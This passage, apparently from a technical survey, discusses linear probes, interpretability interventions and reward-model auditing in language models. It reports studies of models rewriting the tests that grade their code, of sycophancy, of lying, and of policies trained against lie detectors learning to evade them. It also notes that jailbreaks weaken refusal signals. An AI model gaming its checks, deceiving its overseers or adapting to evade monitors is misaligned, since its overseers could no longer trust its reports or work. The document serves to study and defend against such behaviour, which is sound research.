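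A more serious problem, which Ding and Zhang acknowledge, is that the format of the question partly reveals the label. They therefore wrote six controlled families of questions that separate direct causes from shared causes and correlations. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model's own Yes or No answers were both correct on every one of these questions, so there was no gap between them. Ding and Zhang nevertheless take this result as evidence that the gap found elsewhere is not an effect of word association.

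The probe also transfers badly. When Ding and Zhang held two closely matched families out of its training data, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3 percent, while the model answered every question correctly. A probe fitted to one phrasing averaged 67.2 percent accuracy on others. Refitting it for each of five handwritten phrasings restored at least 95 percent accuracy and a gap of at least 26 points. The disagreement therefore persists across phrasings, but the probe's direction changes with the phrasing, which makes it a poor candidate for the model's own representation of the causal answer.

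Ding and Zhang then intervened on layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B. For each question, they measured how much the next-token probabilities differed from those for the reversed question, which swaps cause and effect. Removing the main direction along which the hidden states of such pairs differ shrank this difference by 96.3 percent, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. LEACE, which targets only the answer label, shrank it by 21.6 percent. Either the main direction contains much besides the answer, such as word order, or LEACE erased the label poorly after being fitted on few examples.

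Pushing the hidden state along the same direction by up to two standard deviations changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Replacing the whole hidden state with one from a matched commonsense question corrected 57.1 percent of the model's 42 wrong answers. A state this late in the network probably already contains the answer to the matched question, so the replacement may simply have carried over a Yes or a No.

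The answer format mattered more than any of these edits. Qwen2.5-7B gave the expected answer 26.3 percent of the time when asked for a plain Yes or No, and 98.8 percent when asked to choose between two arrows labelled A and B. The information does reach the output in some formats, but choosing which way an arrow points may be easier than accepting a claim that contradicts common sense.

### Removing the features behind a truth probe

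In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a working truth probe the model uses. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to label factual statements incorrectly as "True" or "False", and studied its hidden states at layer 20. Their probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They obtained its direction by regressing the hidden states on the labels, which gives a result close to the difference between the two classes' means. They avoided logistic regression because changing the penalty on large weights almost completely changed which features were most important, while training accuracy stayed above 98 percent.

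A sparse autoencoder split the hidden state into 16,384 features. Tiwari and colleagues ranked these features by how closely their directions align with the probe, and separately by the gradient of the margin between the tokens "True" and "False". Only 22 features, which they called shared, were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance would give about 2.

Removing 16 shared features flipped 13 percent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. Every output remained a valid "True" or "False". The gap narrowed when the features were ranked on half of the statements and their removal was tested on the other half. Of 800 answers, removing 28 shared features flipped 12.2 percent and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5 percent. Random features again flipped 1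 percent, so the probe-only features do affect the answers, but weakly.

The next table compares other ways of choosing what to remove. The last column is the relative change in the probe's own output.

| Removed | Answers flipped (percent) | Change in probe output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1 | not reported |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6 | 0.40 |
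| 16 shared features | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8 | 0.00 |

The second row limits the conclusion. The ranking by alignment doesn't account for how strongly each feature is active. Features chosen by both alignment and activation strength flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole direction did. So the probe does point to something the model uses, but the probe's geometry alone is not enough to identify the important features.

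The features the model uses may not represent truth, though. In a sample of 800 statements, the unedited model answered "True" 710 times, and 40 percent of its answers were factually correct. If it had followed the instruction to lie, its accuracy would have been close to zero. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from True to False and 4 from False to True, and accuracy fell to 33 percent. Features that only made the model more likely to answer "True" would produce the same pattern.

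In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) replaced each MLP in Gemma-2-2B with a transcoder, which approximates the MLP's computation with a sparse set of features. They graphed how these features influence the score of the next token, the usual endpoint for such a graph. They then built a second graph that ends at the probe's score, and removed the features found in only one of the graphs.

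| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truth score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the two sets of features separate cleanly. This is partly a result of the method, which counts a feature as probe-only when the tracing assigns it little influence on the next token. The comparison also lacks a baseline of random features to show how easily the next token changes. Finally, the next token is a narrow measure of whether a model uses a feature, since a model that detects a toxic quotation might continue the current sentence normally and respond to the toxicity later.

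The separation is weaker for truth. Removing the probe-only features changed a quarter of the next tokens, and features that appear in both graphs accounted for nearly all of the probe's score. In the smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features did not change the truth score, so that test provides no evidence about truth there.

### Hidden states that rescue an answer

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* avoids part of this difficulty because its probes predict how an intervention affects the model's answer. The intervention copies a hidden state from a run with written reasoning into a run that answers directly. The state is labeled "recovering" if it corrects the direct answer and "failed" if it doesn't.

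Probes decoded the label with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B over 25 tasks. Probes trained on one task did better than chance on another in 587 of 600 pairings. The question-specific directions described earlier raised accuracy above that of written reasoning in both models. Turning the hidden state toward the average of a question's failed states cut accuracy to 9 percent for Llama and 16 percent for Qwen.

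The directions even corrected the model's answers to 64 percent (Llama) and 70 percent (Qwen) of the questions it had got wrong both with and without written reasoning. Selection could produce much of this apparent hidden knowledge. A chain of reasoning supplies around 200 states to try, and on a yes-or-no question some of them will push the model toward the right answer by chance. Using a regression model to predict the direction from the direct prompt, without access to the answer, brought no improvement.

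Llama solves 9 percent of the GSM8K problems when it answers directly and 85 percent when it writes out its reasoning. Editing the model with the directions matched the higher figure, a gain too large to be explained by luck. The edited model wrote an average of 39 tokens per problem, including intermediate sums such as $21 + $50 = $71. This suggests that the edit started a short calculation in the tokens that followed, rather than releasing a finished answer from the hidden state. A test limited to the first token would have missed this calculation.

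### Decoded concepts that do drive behaviour

Refusal is the clearest case of a decoded direction that controls what a model writes. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) computes this direction as the difference between the mean hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions. Chat models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests complied with many of them after the direction was removed from every layer and token, which left no intact copy for later layers to use. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

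A probe that separates harmful from harmless instructions may be detecting either harmfulness or refusal, because the two groups differ in both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by using instructions that the model handles wrongly, such as harmful requests that it accepts. At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden states for these requests lie near those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, the hidden states lie near those for harmless requests that the model accepts. The hidden state therefore mainly reflects harmfulness at the earlier position and the decision to accept or refuse at the later one.

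Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a model's hidden states makes it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* therefore appends a question to a harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model should reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No".

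Probes can decode harmfulness from a model's hidden states, and the model uses this signal, but the signal doesn't determine the answer by itself. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also left the harmfulness signal mostly intact. In these cases a harmfulness probe labels the request correctly, but the model still complies.

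Refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over safety and over missing abilities. Adding any of these directions has much the same effect, but other components of refusal remain after ablation.

Another candidate comes from mathematics. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small neural network to predict from a hidden state whether the model would solve a problem. They then zeroed the 1 percent of hidden-state entries that this probe weighted most. Doing this in layer 5 of a Qwen model trained for reasoning lowered its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 75.2 to 1.2 percent, while zeroing random entries left it at 74.4 percent. A similar edit in layer 2 lowered mathematics scores sharply but hardly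 affected factual recall.

These entries are clearly important to the computation, but it is less certain that they matter because they encode the chance of success. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the chosen entries may overlap with those that have unusually large values, which a network can depend on for other reasons.

### Unused, overridden or misread

At least three explanations are possible when a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, and they make different predictions. The model may not use the concept, another signal may outweigh it, or the probe may detect a correlate that the model doesn't treat as the concept.

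| Explanation | Removing the concept | Removing the rival signal | Testing the probe where its usual cues mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | No change in the margin | No return of the right answer through this concept | Probe still works |
| Overridden | Margin moves further toward the wrong answer | Right answer returns | Probe still works |
| Correlate | Depends on what the correlate does | No clear prediction | Probe fails |

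Counting changed answers can fail to distinguish the first two rows. Suppose the evidence in a story adds 1.5 to the margin of the right answer over the wrong one, and common sense subtracts 4, leaving a margin of −2.5. With only two possible answers, the right one gets a probability of 7.6 percent. Erasing the evidence lowers the margin to −4 and the probability to 1.8 percent. The answer is wrong both times, so a count of changed answers would show no effect even though the model uses the evidence. Correcting the answer would take a push that makes the evidence at least about 2.7 times as strong.

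*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) provides some of the best evidence for an unused concept. In trials where a model picked the wrong value from about 50 candidates, a probe on the final layer recovered the right value 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for guessing. Only the output matrix follows that layer, so little processing remains after the probe. But the right value may have come a close second in the model's own scores. In that case, the output matrix did use the information, and something else outweighed it.

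*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) also reads the answer from the model's own output layer, a step between the probe and the behaviour. Its hardest cases are sentences like "Mary promised John to leave", where the reader must work out that Mary is leaving. On these, the probe of a 14-billion-parameter model was right every time, while the output layer and the model's behaviour were both right 79.2 percent of the time. The information is therefore lost between the hidden state and the output scores, but the result doesn't show whether the concept gets no weight there or too little.

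*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) fits one probe to predict whether a mathematics problem is solvable and another to predict whether the model calls it solvable. It takes a low cosine similarity between the two probes' weights as a sign that the model represents these separately. This is weak evidence, as it is for reward heads, because a probe's weights also depend on the noise they cancel.

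The correlate explanation has direct support for truth. Palit and colleagues found that one of the most informative features behind their truth probe activates on the names of cities and countries, which appear in many of the dataset's false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Another activates on the style of news reports. A probe built on such features can score well on the dataset even though they wouldn't help the model judge a claim about medicine. The same explanation fits the transfer failures that Ding and Zhang found and the truth probes that Bao and colleagues found to fail on negated statements.

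The best evidence that one signal can override another comes from sycophancy. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) copies hidden states between runs with and without a user's mistaken opinion. Copying a state from the run without the opinion made a Llama model less sycophantic, and copying in the other direction made it more sycophantic. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that, in three models of up to 8 billion parameters, many of the attention heads that matter for sycophancy also matter when the model lies.

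Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, traced where in the model a user's opinion begins to affect the answer. They selected science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly alone but incorrectly after the user endorsed a wrong option. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options without stating an opinion, which changes the letter the model should give. Patching in the last token's hidden state from the neutral run began to undo the effect of the opinion around layer 12, but undid the effect of the swapped letters only from layer 17 on, so the opinion takes effect before the model retrieves an answer.

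A small set of early attention heads carries the opinion. Disabling these heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on neutral questions, as the override explanation predicts. In Mistral and Gemma models, the same signal is spread over more heads.

In these runs, the user's opinion changes which answer the model retrieves, rather than overriding a correct answer it has already retrieved. The later heads that retrieve answers encode the correct option in the neutral run and the user's option in the sycophantic run, so a probe on those heads in the sycophantic run would give the same wrong answer as the model. Chen and colleagues found a different mechanism when the user only asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. Without an alternative to adopt, the model relies on a separate set of heads that suppress its original answer and promote another.

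## Training on a reward that ignores a concept

Training can make fabricated citations more common even if the reward gives no weight to fabrication, because answers with fabricated citations may have other qualities that the reward favours. The InstructGPT objective, with its drift penalty of strength β, lets us calculate how large this effect can be. Of all possible policies, the best one under this objective is

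π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting model, or reference policy, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. To check this, solve the formula for π₀ and substitute it into the objective:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) = β log Z(x) − β log( π(y|x) / π\*(y|x) )

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second log ratio, averaged over responses sampled from the policy, is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*.

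### What happens to the odds of a fabricated citation

For a single prompt, the best policy multiplies the odds of a fabricated citation by

(average of exp(r/β) over answers with fabricated citations) / (average of exp(r/β) over answers with real ones)

Both averages weight answers by their probability under the reference policy. Suppose that this policy fabricates citations in 10 percent of its answers and that β = 0.1.

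| Rewards | Odds multiplied by | New rate of fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all answers | 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 extra for all fabricated answers and no real ones | 148 | 94% |
| 0.5 extra for 60% of fabricated answers and 30% of real ones | 2.0 | 18% |
| Equal averages, but a standard deviation of 0.3 for fabricated answers and 0.2 for real ones | 12 | 58% |

When all the rewards are equal, training leaves fabrication at its reference rate. In the second row, the reward model adds 0.5 to fabricated answers because they look more thorough. Training then multiplies the odds of fabrication by e⁵, from 1:9 to about 16:1.

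This 148-fold increase happens only when looking thorough and fabricating citations always go together. In the third row, where the link is weaker, the odds only double. A smaller β would barely change that factor, because it can't exceed 60/30 = 2.

The last row, which assumes that rewards are normally distributed, matters for the medical example, where the auditor knows only that both averages are 2.3. The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers, so the group with the wider spread of rewards gains. That gain comes mostly from answers about three standard deviations above their group's average, which a short training run might never sample.

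The formula describes the end point of perfect training, with a fixed reward and a policy that can set the probability of every answer separately. Real training stops earlier and adjusts weights that all answers share, so the rate of fabrication can change even when rewards are equal. The result depends heavily on β. With β = 1, a bonus of 0.5 for every fabricated answer raises the rate from 10 to only 15 percent.

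### When quality costs effort

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that an ignored quality gets worse, because effort is limited and the policy spends it elsewhere. They adapt an economic model of employees whose employer measures only part of their work. A policy divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, each with diminishing returns. Quality i has a true importance u_i and, if the evaluation covers it, a weight s_i in the evaluation. The policy acts as if the quality's weight were

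λs_i + (1 − λ)u_i if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)u_i if it does not

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the evaluation drives behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that every quality outside the evaluation then gets less effort than would be best for the developer.

Suppose clarity and accurate citations are equally important, but an evaluation covers only clarity. With u = 1 for both, s = 1 for clarity and 0 for citations, and λ = 0.8, the policy's weights are 1 for clarity and 0.2 for citations. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, effort is proportional to the squared weights, so accurate citations get about 4 percent of the effort instead of half.

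The conclusion follows closely from how the model assigns the weights, and Wang and Huang offer no experiments, but it is consistent with the exponential formula. If checking references takes up space that the policy could use for rewarded qualities, answers with real citations score lower on those qualities, and fabrication becomes correlated with them.

They also propose an index that developers could compute before deployment, the policy's weight on a quality divided by its true importance. A value above 1 is supposed to predict too much effort on that quality, but this can fail. Suppose three qualities each have a true importance of 1 and policy weights of 1.1, 5 and 0.2. With square-root returns, the first gets 5 percent of the effort instead of the third it should get, because the second gets most of it. The index does rank the qualities correctly when they are equally important and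 have the same returns.

A reward model with a single score can evaluate more than one dimension of quality, because a linear head can respond to any number of concepts. Wang and Huang go too far when they argue otherwise. In their own model, a single score that weighted every quality by its true importance would cause no distortion. Distortion comes from concepts whose reward gap is zero or has the wrong size.

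### Retraining only the head

If the last hidden state already encodes the concept, developers can retrain only the head. The idea comes from image classification. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson studied classifiers that relied on misleading cues such as the background, even though the layers below the last one often encoded the object well too. They corrected much of the problem by retraining the last layer on a small set of images in which the cue no longer predicted the answer.

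For a reward head, the new data would be pairs of answers that differ only in whether the citation is real, with the real one preferred. Each training step then moves w against Δμ. If the reward gap starts at zero, the smallest change that makes it −1 is

change in w = −Δμ / |Δμ|²

Suppose again that fabrication shifts a single entry of h by 0.02. The head then needs a weight of −50 on that entry. If the entry otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 0.002, the new weight adds only 0.1 points of noise to the reward. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it would add 1 point, as much as the intended gap.

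In *SparseRM*, the closest experiment on reward models, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) froze Gemma-2-9B-it and trained only a small neural network on its hidden states at layer 31, using about 1,000 preference pairs per task. The network ranked between 90 and 95 percent of new pairs correctly on three tasks. They built a new reward model this way and did not try to repair one that ignored a concept. Most of the work in such a repair would be collecting matched pairs, and retraining on too narrow a set could weaken the head's response to everything else.

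### Heads built on sparse or factored features

Liu and colleagues' main method limits what the head can read. They use a sparse autoencoder to find 128 features that are active more often in preferred responses and 128 that are active more often in rejected ones. The head receives the hidden state's component along each of these 256 directions. The table gives the percentage of pairs the head ranked correctly.

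| Input to the head | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |

Random directions do almost as well, so information about preferences must be spread widely through the hidden state. Liu and colleagues also used the reward models to filter training data for policies. Using the selected directions instead of the whole hidden state improved the policies by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. With 1,000 test pairs for safety, a difference of 1.2 points could easily be due to chance.

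This selection can't recover an ignored concept. If fabricated citations are equally common in preferred and rejected responses, their features won't be among the 256 selected, so the head can no longer use them.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) keep the whole dictionary in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. Their model, SARM, drops the upper half of a Llama model's layers and computes the reward as a weighted sum of sparse features, so a person can read each feature's weight and change it by hand. When they multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, rewards for the preferred answers to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution of all other rewards hardly changed.

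The sparse design did not make the reward model less accurate. A version with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an older Skywork model with 7.5 billion. Replacing the pretrained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. SARM has an adjustable weight for an ignored concept only if its dictionary contains a feature for that concept. Even then, training on preferences alone does no more to make SARM's head use the feature than it would to make an ordinary head use the concept.

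*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the hidden state into two parts and gives the reward head only one. A second head predicts preferences from the other part, and training penalises the network when those predictions are accurate. The first part should end up with everything that predicts preferences, and the second with the rest, such as length or flattery. Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models, better policies and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

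But the method separates the two parts using only preference labels. If labelers reward length, length predicts their preferences, so by the method's criterion it belongs in the first part. If they never check citations, fabrication belongs in the second part, which the reward head can't use. This factoring can therefore make a reward model ignore fabrication more thoroughly.

### Subtracting a probe's score

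A probe brings in labels for the concept itself. The simplest way to use it is to subtract its score s, multiplied by a strength k, from the reward:

r′ = r − ks

If the probe is linear and reads the same hidden state as the head, with s = v·h + c, subtracting ks from the reward is equivalent to changing the head's weights from w to w − kv. The reward gap becomes w·Δμ − k(v·Δμ). Suppose the probe's score is 4 points higher on average for fabricated citations and k is 0.1, so the average penalty is 0.4. If the penalty is the same for every fabricated answer and β = 0.1, it cuts a 10 percent rate of fabrication to 0.2 percent. But if these answers still get 0.5 more reward for looking thorough, they keep a net bonus of 0.1, and the rate rises to 23 percent. Developers therefore need to know how much the head rewards features that correlate with fabrication before they choose k.

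Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested such a penalty on open reward models in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. Their probe, trained on about 400 labelled answers, reached 94 percent accuracy at layer 16. Their first training set contained only matters of opinion, and the probe learned to penalise all agreement. So they added questions with right answers, labelling agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

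In the test, a language model commented on poems after the user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged how much the stated opinion shifted the tone. Papadatos and Freedman generated up to 32 comments per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. With UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, choosing from more comments made the selected ones more sycophantic under the original reward and less sycophantic under the penalised reward. With a smaller reward model, the original reward already reduced sycophancy, and the penalty reduced it further.

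The experiment selected among finished responses and did not train a policy, so it put only mild pressure on the probe. The probe may have detected strong opinions rather than sycophancy, because the sycophantic training examples for poems were strongly positive or negative and the others were neutral. Selecting with such a probe would favour bland comments, which would also shrink the measured effect of the user's opinion.

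In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used a similar penalty during reinforcement learning. They trained small models on programming problems and let them edit the tests that graded their code. A response earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. To find a direction for cutting corners, Wu and Tang took the mean difference across 60 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair about cutting corners and the other about doing a job properly. None of the sentences were about programming. Scores along this direction separated responses that rewrote the tests from other responses with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions such as verbosity and formality.

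Their training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), generates several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards within the group. Wu and Tang standardised the direction's scores within each group to get a value z, and penalised only responses with z above zero. One version subtracted αz from the reward, and the other multiplied the reward by 1 − ασ(z). The table gives results in percent for α = 2. Wu and Tang measured problem-solving with the tests locked.

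| Training | Phi-4-mini, rewrites tests | Phi-4-mini, solves problem | Llama 3B, rewrites tests | Llama 3B, solves problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Subtracted penalty | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from a language model acting as judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Multiplied penalty | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |

With α set to 2, the multiplied penalty turns every positive reward with an above-average z negative, because σ(z) is greater than 0.5 when z is positive. At z = 1, a successful rewrite worth 3.5 points gets −1.6. The subtracted penalty leaves it with 1.5, which is still more than honest code gets when it compiles but fails. The change of sign probably explains why raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's rate of rewriting from 84.0 to 24.9 percent, and why higher values brought little further change.

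Correct solutions with an above-average z also lose their reward, but the penalty hardly changed how many problems the models solved when they trained without access to the tests. It is unclear how the method distinguishes between responses to the same prompt, because Wu and Tang write that they read the hidden state at the prompt's last token, which all those responses share. They also point out that developers can usually deny the model access to the tests instead.

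### Using a probe as the reward

A probe can also replace the reward model for a concept that is expensive to check. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search, first labelled claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not. The researchers trained probes on these labels, using a small attention mechanism that can combine several tokens. Training and use then went as follows:

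1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the policy decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. Two further probes estimate whether the retraction or correction resolves the problem.
4. Their estimate, multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, becomes the reward.

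The full system, using the best of 32 attempts at each correction, reduced false claims by 58 percent. Of that reduction, 35 points came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, 13 came from the corrections themselves, and only 10 came from the trained policy making fewer false claims unaided. The policy made about 63 claims per answer, as many as before, so it did not improve by saying less. Most of its benchmark scores barely changed, but its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

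Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 to have Gemini check everything. The probes also used information that Gemma did not express when asked. In choosing the best of 256 corrections, they beat Gemma's own written ratings by almost 15 percentage points. The final evaluation relied on the same Gemini procedure that supplied the training labels, so the policy may have learned some of that procedure's errors, although Prasad and colleagues also audited labels by hand.

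Labels for such probes can be cheap. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), labels for a probe that supplied the training reward cost about $2.43. The probe learned from 500 responses, each judged separately on each criterion in a grading rubric.

However, an accurate probe does not always provide a useful reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses probes to train a model that writes practice tasks, points out that such a probe may give almost the same score to everything the current policy produces. A constant reward cancels out of the exponential formula, and in GRPO every response then matches its group's average, so the policy learns nothing. Measuring the variance of the reward on the policy's own outputs before training can catch this problem.

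### Lie detectors in preference labelling

A probe can also help the people who label preferences, so that the concept enters the reward through their choices. Cundy and Gleave (2025) simulated this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using 65,000 examples. Each example had a truthful answer to a question and a deceptive one that contradicted information in the prompt. They used 5 percent of the data to train a linear probe for deception on hidden states from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

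The simulated labelers usually prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector flags it for closer review. An undetected lie is worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, labelers choose an undetected lie over the truth 73 percent of the time and a detected lie 12 percent of the time (the paper gives about 5 percent). Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on these choices and then trained a policy with GRPO. They also trained policies directly on the choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

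| Training method | Lies that the detector catches | Lies by the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Training can increase lying even when the average lie scores less than the truth, as in the first row. With a detector that catches 57 percent of lies, the average lie is worth 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 = 0.29 points, compared with 1 point for the truth. But a policy can learn to favour the lies that score best, and the exponential formula gives those nearly all the weight. With exact rewards and β = 0.1, the researchers' default, the odds of lying would rise about 220-fold even with a detector that catches 99 percent of lies.

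The policy in the second row stayed mostly honest despite this incentive. Cundy and Gleave suggest that when undetected lies are rare in the data, the reward model doesn't learn to recognise and reward them. In line with this, a stronger reward model, trained on the true point values, generally led to more lying. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, the rate of lying fell toward zero as β increased, because the penalty kept the policy close to an honest starting model. DPO policies learned from fixed pairs of answers rather than from their own, which may be why they lied in less than 25 percent of cases at realistic detection rates.

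Better detection brings more false alarms, each of which takes up a reviewer's time. When the share of lies caught rose from about 68 to 91 percent, the share of truthful answers flagged rose from 0.1 to 1 percent.

In all these methods, optimising against a probe can make it a worse measure of the concept, because training favours whatever scores well, including outputs that the probe scores highly by mistake. Prasad and colleagues limited one form of this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. Because the probes read the frozen copy's hidden states, the policy could change its reward only by changing its text. In their experiment, the probes ranked corrections as well after training as before.

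The training method may also matter. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that toxicity remained detectable when DPO used a probe's judgements, but found no such advantage for supervised fine-tuning with a probe. Toxicity is easy to see in the text, so the result may not apply to deception. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the policy has adapted to the detector.

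## What an auditor can conclude from a probe

An auditor who probes for a concept and also tests whether the model uses it can end up with any of four combinations.

| Decodable? | Used? | What the result supports | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The concept helps to explain the output on the tested inputs | The edit also changed a correlated concept or produced unnatural hidden states |
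| Yes | No | On the tested inputs, any effect of the concept is too small for the test to detect | An incomplete erasure, a second copy, too few examples, or use in other contexts |
| No | Yes | The model holds the information in a form or place that the probe can't read | The two versions of the text differed in something besides the concept |
| No | No | The tested layers show no sign of the concept | A stronger probe, another layer or token, more data, or other contexts |

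A model can use a concept that a probe fails to decode because the probe is too weak. For example, a linear probe can't decode a concept that depends on whether two entries of h are equal. Amnesic probing can't reveal that the model uses such a concept, because it erases only what a probe has found. The auditor can instead write two versions of a text that differ only in the concept and compare the model's outputs, which requires no probe.

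If a linear reward head has a reward gap for the concept, a linear probe on the last hidden state will find the concept given enough training data. A probe on an earlier layer may miss it even then.

### An audit in order

The auditor in the medical example has a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 and two average rewards of 2.3. Finding out whether the reward model depends on fabrication takes five steps:

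1. Write each answer twice, once with a real citation and once with a fabricated one of the same length and style. Also write control pairs in which one real citation replaces another.
2. Fit a probe on some topics and test it on others. Compare it with probes trained on random labels and with a probe on a copy of the network with random weights.
3. Compute the reward gap and its confidence interval. Compare the spread of the differences with the spread in the control pairs.
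4. Erase fabrication at several layers. Train new probes on new answers to check that it is gone, and compare the change in score with the effect of removing random subspaces of the same size.
5. Repeat the measurements on other kinds of text, such as other medical specialties, longer answers, and answers from the policy in training.

The matched inputs come first because any difference in length or style would distort the probe, the reward gap and the erasure. The reward gap comes before the erasure because it can be measured without editing the hidden states, so it avoids the ways an erasure can fail. If the gap is large on well-matched pairs, the score depends on fabrication, and the erasure can only help locate where that dependence arises.

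Even if neither the average nor the spread changes with fabrication, the erasure can reveal two pathways that cancel each other out. This matters because further training could remove one pathway and leave the other.

If erasing a concept doesn't change the scores, an auditor can conclude that the reward model ignores it only if the same procedure can detect a concept the model does use. The auditor could test the procedure on length, after confirming with rewritten answers that the reward model responds to length. If erasing length also leaves the scores unchanged, the procedure doesn't work on this model, and its result for fabrication isn't evidence that the model ignores fabrication.

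### How small is a gap of 0.02?

Suppose the auditor scores 400 matched pairs. The fabricated version scores 0.02 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. The 95 percent confidence interval is

0.02 ± 1.96 × 1.5 / √400 = 0.02 ± 0.147

or about −0.13 to 0.17. The reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so the gap in these 400 pairs is exactly 0.02. The interval describes the uncertainty about the average gap over all the answers from which the auditor drew the sample.

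The interval from the 400 pairs includes zero, but it is too wide for the auditor to conclude that fabrication has no effect. If the rate of fabrication was 10 percent before training, a gap at the top of the interval would raise it to 37 percent, and a gap at the bottom would cut it to 3 percent. These figures come from the exponential formula for the best policy, with β = 0.1 and the same bonus for every fabricated answer.

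Whether a bound is tight enough depends on the smallest effect that matters. Suppose the developers can accept a rise in fabrication from 10 to 15 percent. That multiplies the odds by 1.59, which corresponds to a reward gap of

β × ln 1.59 ≈ 0.46β

With β = 1, the threshold is 0.46, and the whole interval lies well below it. Reducing β to 0.1 lowers the threshold to 0.046, and the interval then extends far above it. If the measured gap stayed at 0.02, the auditor would need about 12,500 pairs to bring the top of the interval below 0.046.

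The auditor must fix this threshold before seeing the data. Otherwise the auditor could easily see an interval that ends at 0.17, declare that only effects above 0.2 matter, and pass the model. Fixing the threshold in advance also prevents the auditor from failing a model over a trivial gap. With a million pairs, a gap of 0.02 would be clearly different from zero but still too small to matter by the developers' own standard.

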